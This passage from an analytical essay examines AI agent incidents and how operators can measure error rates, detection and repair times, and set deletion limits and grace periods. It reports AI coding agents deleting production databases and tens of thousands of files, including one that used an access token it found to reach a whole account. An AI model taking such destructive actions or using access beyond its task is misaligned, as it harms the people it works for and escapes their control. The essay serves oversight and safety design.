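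The biggest loss in these reports may not have involved AI. In October 2026, sources told a Swedish newspaper that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a reality show and that hundreds of days of work were permanently lost, as Örn (2026) relays in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed human error and a failed backup, according to Prada (2026) in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*. Editors have to re-edit the whole season, and the premiere has moved to 2027.

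Incident collections can repeat such errors. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data.

None of this evidence shows how often agents cause damage. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by a company that sells security software for AI agents, counts 188 cases of damage without an attacker. If agents carried out a million tasks in that time, that is about one case per 5,000 tasks, and if they carried out a billion, about one per five million. The cases also don't show what share of accidents people can repair, because someone who restores a file in a minute has nothing to report, a company that loses its records for good may prefer to keep quiet, and journalists pick the dramatic stories. Most of the cases involve data,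 which people can easily back up in advance, unlike a worker's eyesight.

They do show that an agent can do serious damage in seconds, and that recovery can depend on a copy the agent can't reach. They also suggest that reversibility depends partly on design. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers who deleted a volume on its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but programs that sent the same command had no grace period. Railway has since changed its software to give programs the same 48 hours, which brings Kosoy's assumption somewhat closer to the truth for its customers.

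### Measuring the stakes

An operator can check whether the low-stakes condition holds by measuring how often the system makes mistakes, how much it can lose per hour, how soon somebody notices and how long repairs take.

Suppose a system errs in one of 10,000 decisions, makes 1,000 decisions an hour, and its operators detect and correct a fault after five hours. The expected number of errors before correction is

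1,000 × 5 × 1/10,000 = 0.5.

If errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 39 per cent, and the chance of two or more is 9 per cent.

An expected half an error in five hours may be trivial or ruinous. Say each error loses $200 an hour until someone repairs it, and takes five hours to detect and three more to repair. Each error then costs $1,600, so the expected cost of five hours of operation is $800, which most businesses could bear. But if correction repairs the damage without lowering the error rate, the system makes 876 errors in a year, which cost $1.4 million. And if one error in 1,000 is beyond repair, there is a 58 per cent chance of at least one such error in the year.

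The greatest possible loss depends on what the system is able to do, so its past behaviour is a poor guide to it. The PocketOS agent was working on a routine task in a test environment, but the access token it found on the user's computer gave it access to the customer's entire Railway account. An operator should assume that everything the system can access could be lost at once.

Detection times are easier to measure. Operators can plant harmless faults and time how long people take to notice them. They can measure repair times by restoring a backup as an exercise, which also tests whether the backup works.

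Detection helps only if it is faster than the harm. In September 2026, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. If the deletions ran at a steady pace, about 28,000 files would have been gone before a monitor that stepped in after one minute could act. A limit on deletions per minute would have protected more files, as would a delay before deletions became final. That delay has to be longer than people take to notice the deletion. With a 48-hour delay, a volume deleted at 6 p.m. on Friday is permanently gone before the office opens on Monday.

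Some errors are never noticed, such as a slightly misleading result in a research paper. Their detection time has no upper limit, and a low count of known errors gives no information about them. The world Christiano describes, which deteriorates in a thousand small steps, could do well on all these measurements.

At the plant, an alarm that stops the start-up after one hour cuts the release from ten steps to one, but it saves the workers' sight only if the gas takes longer than an hour to blind them.
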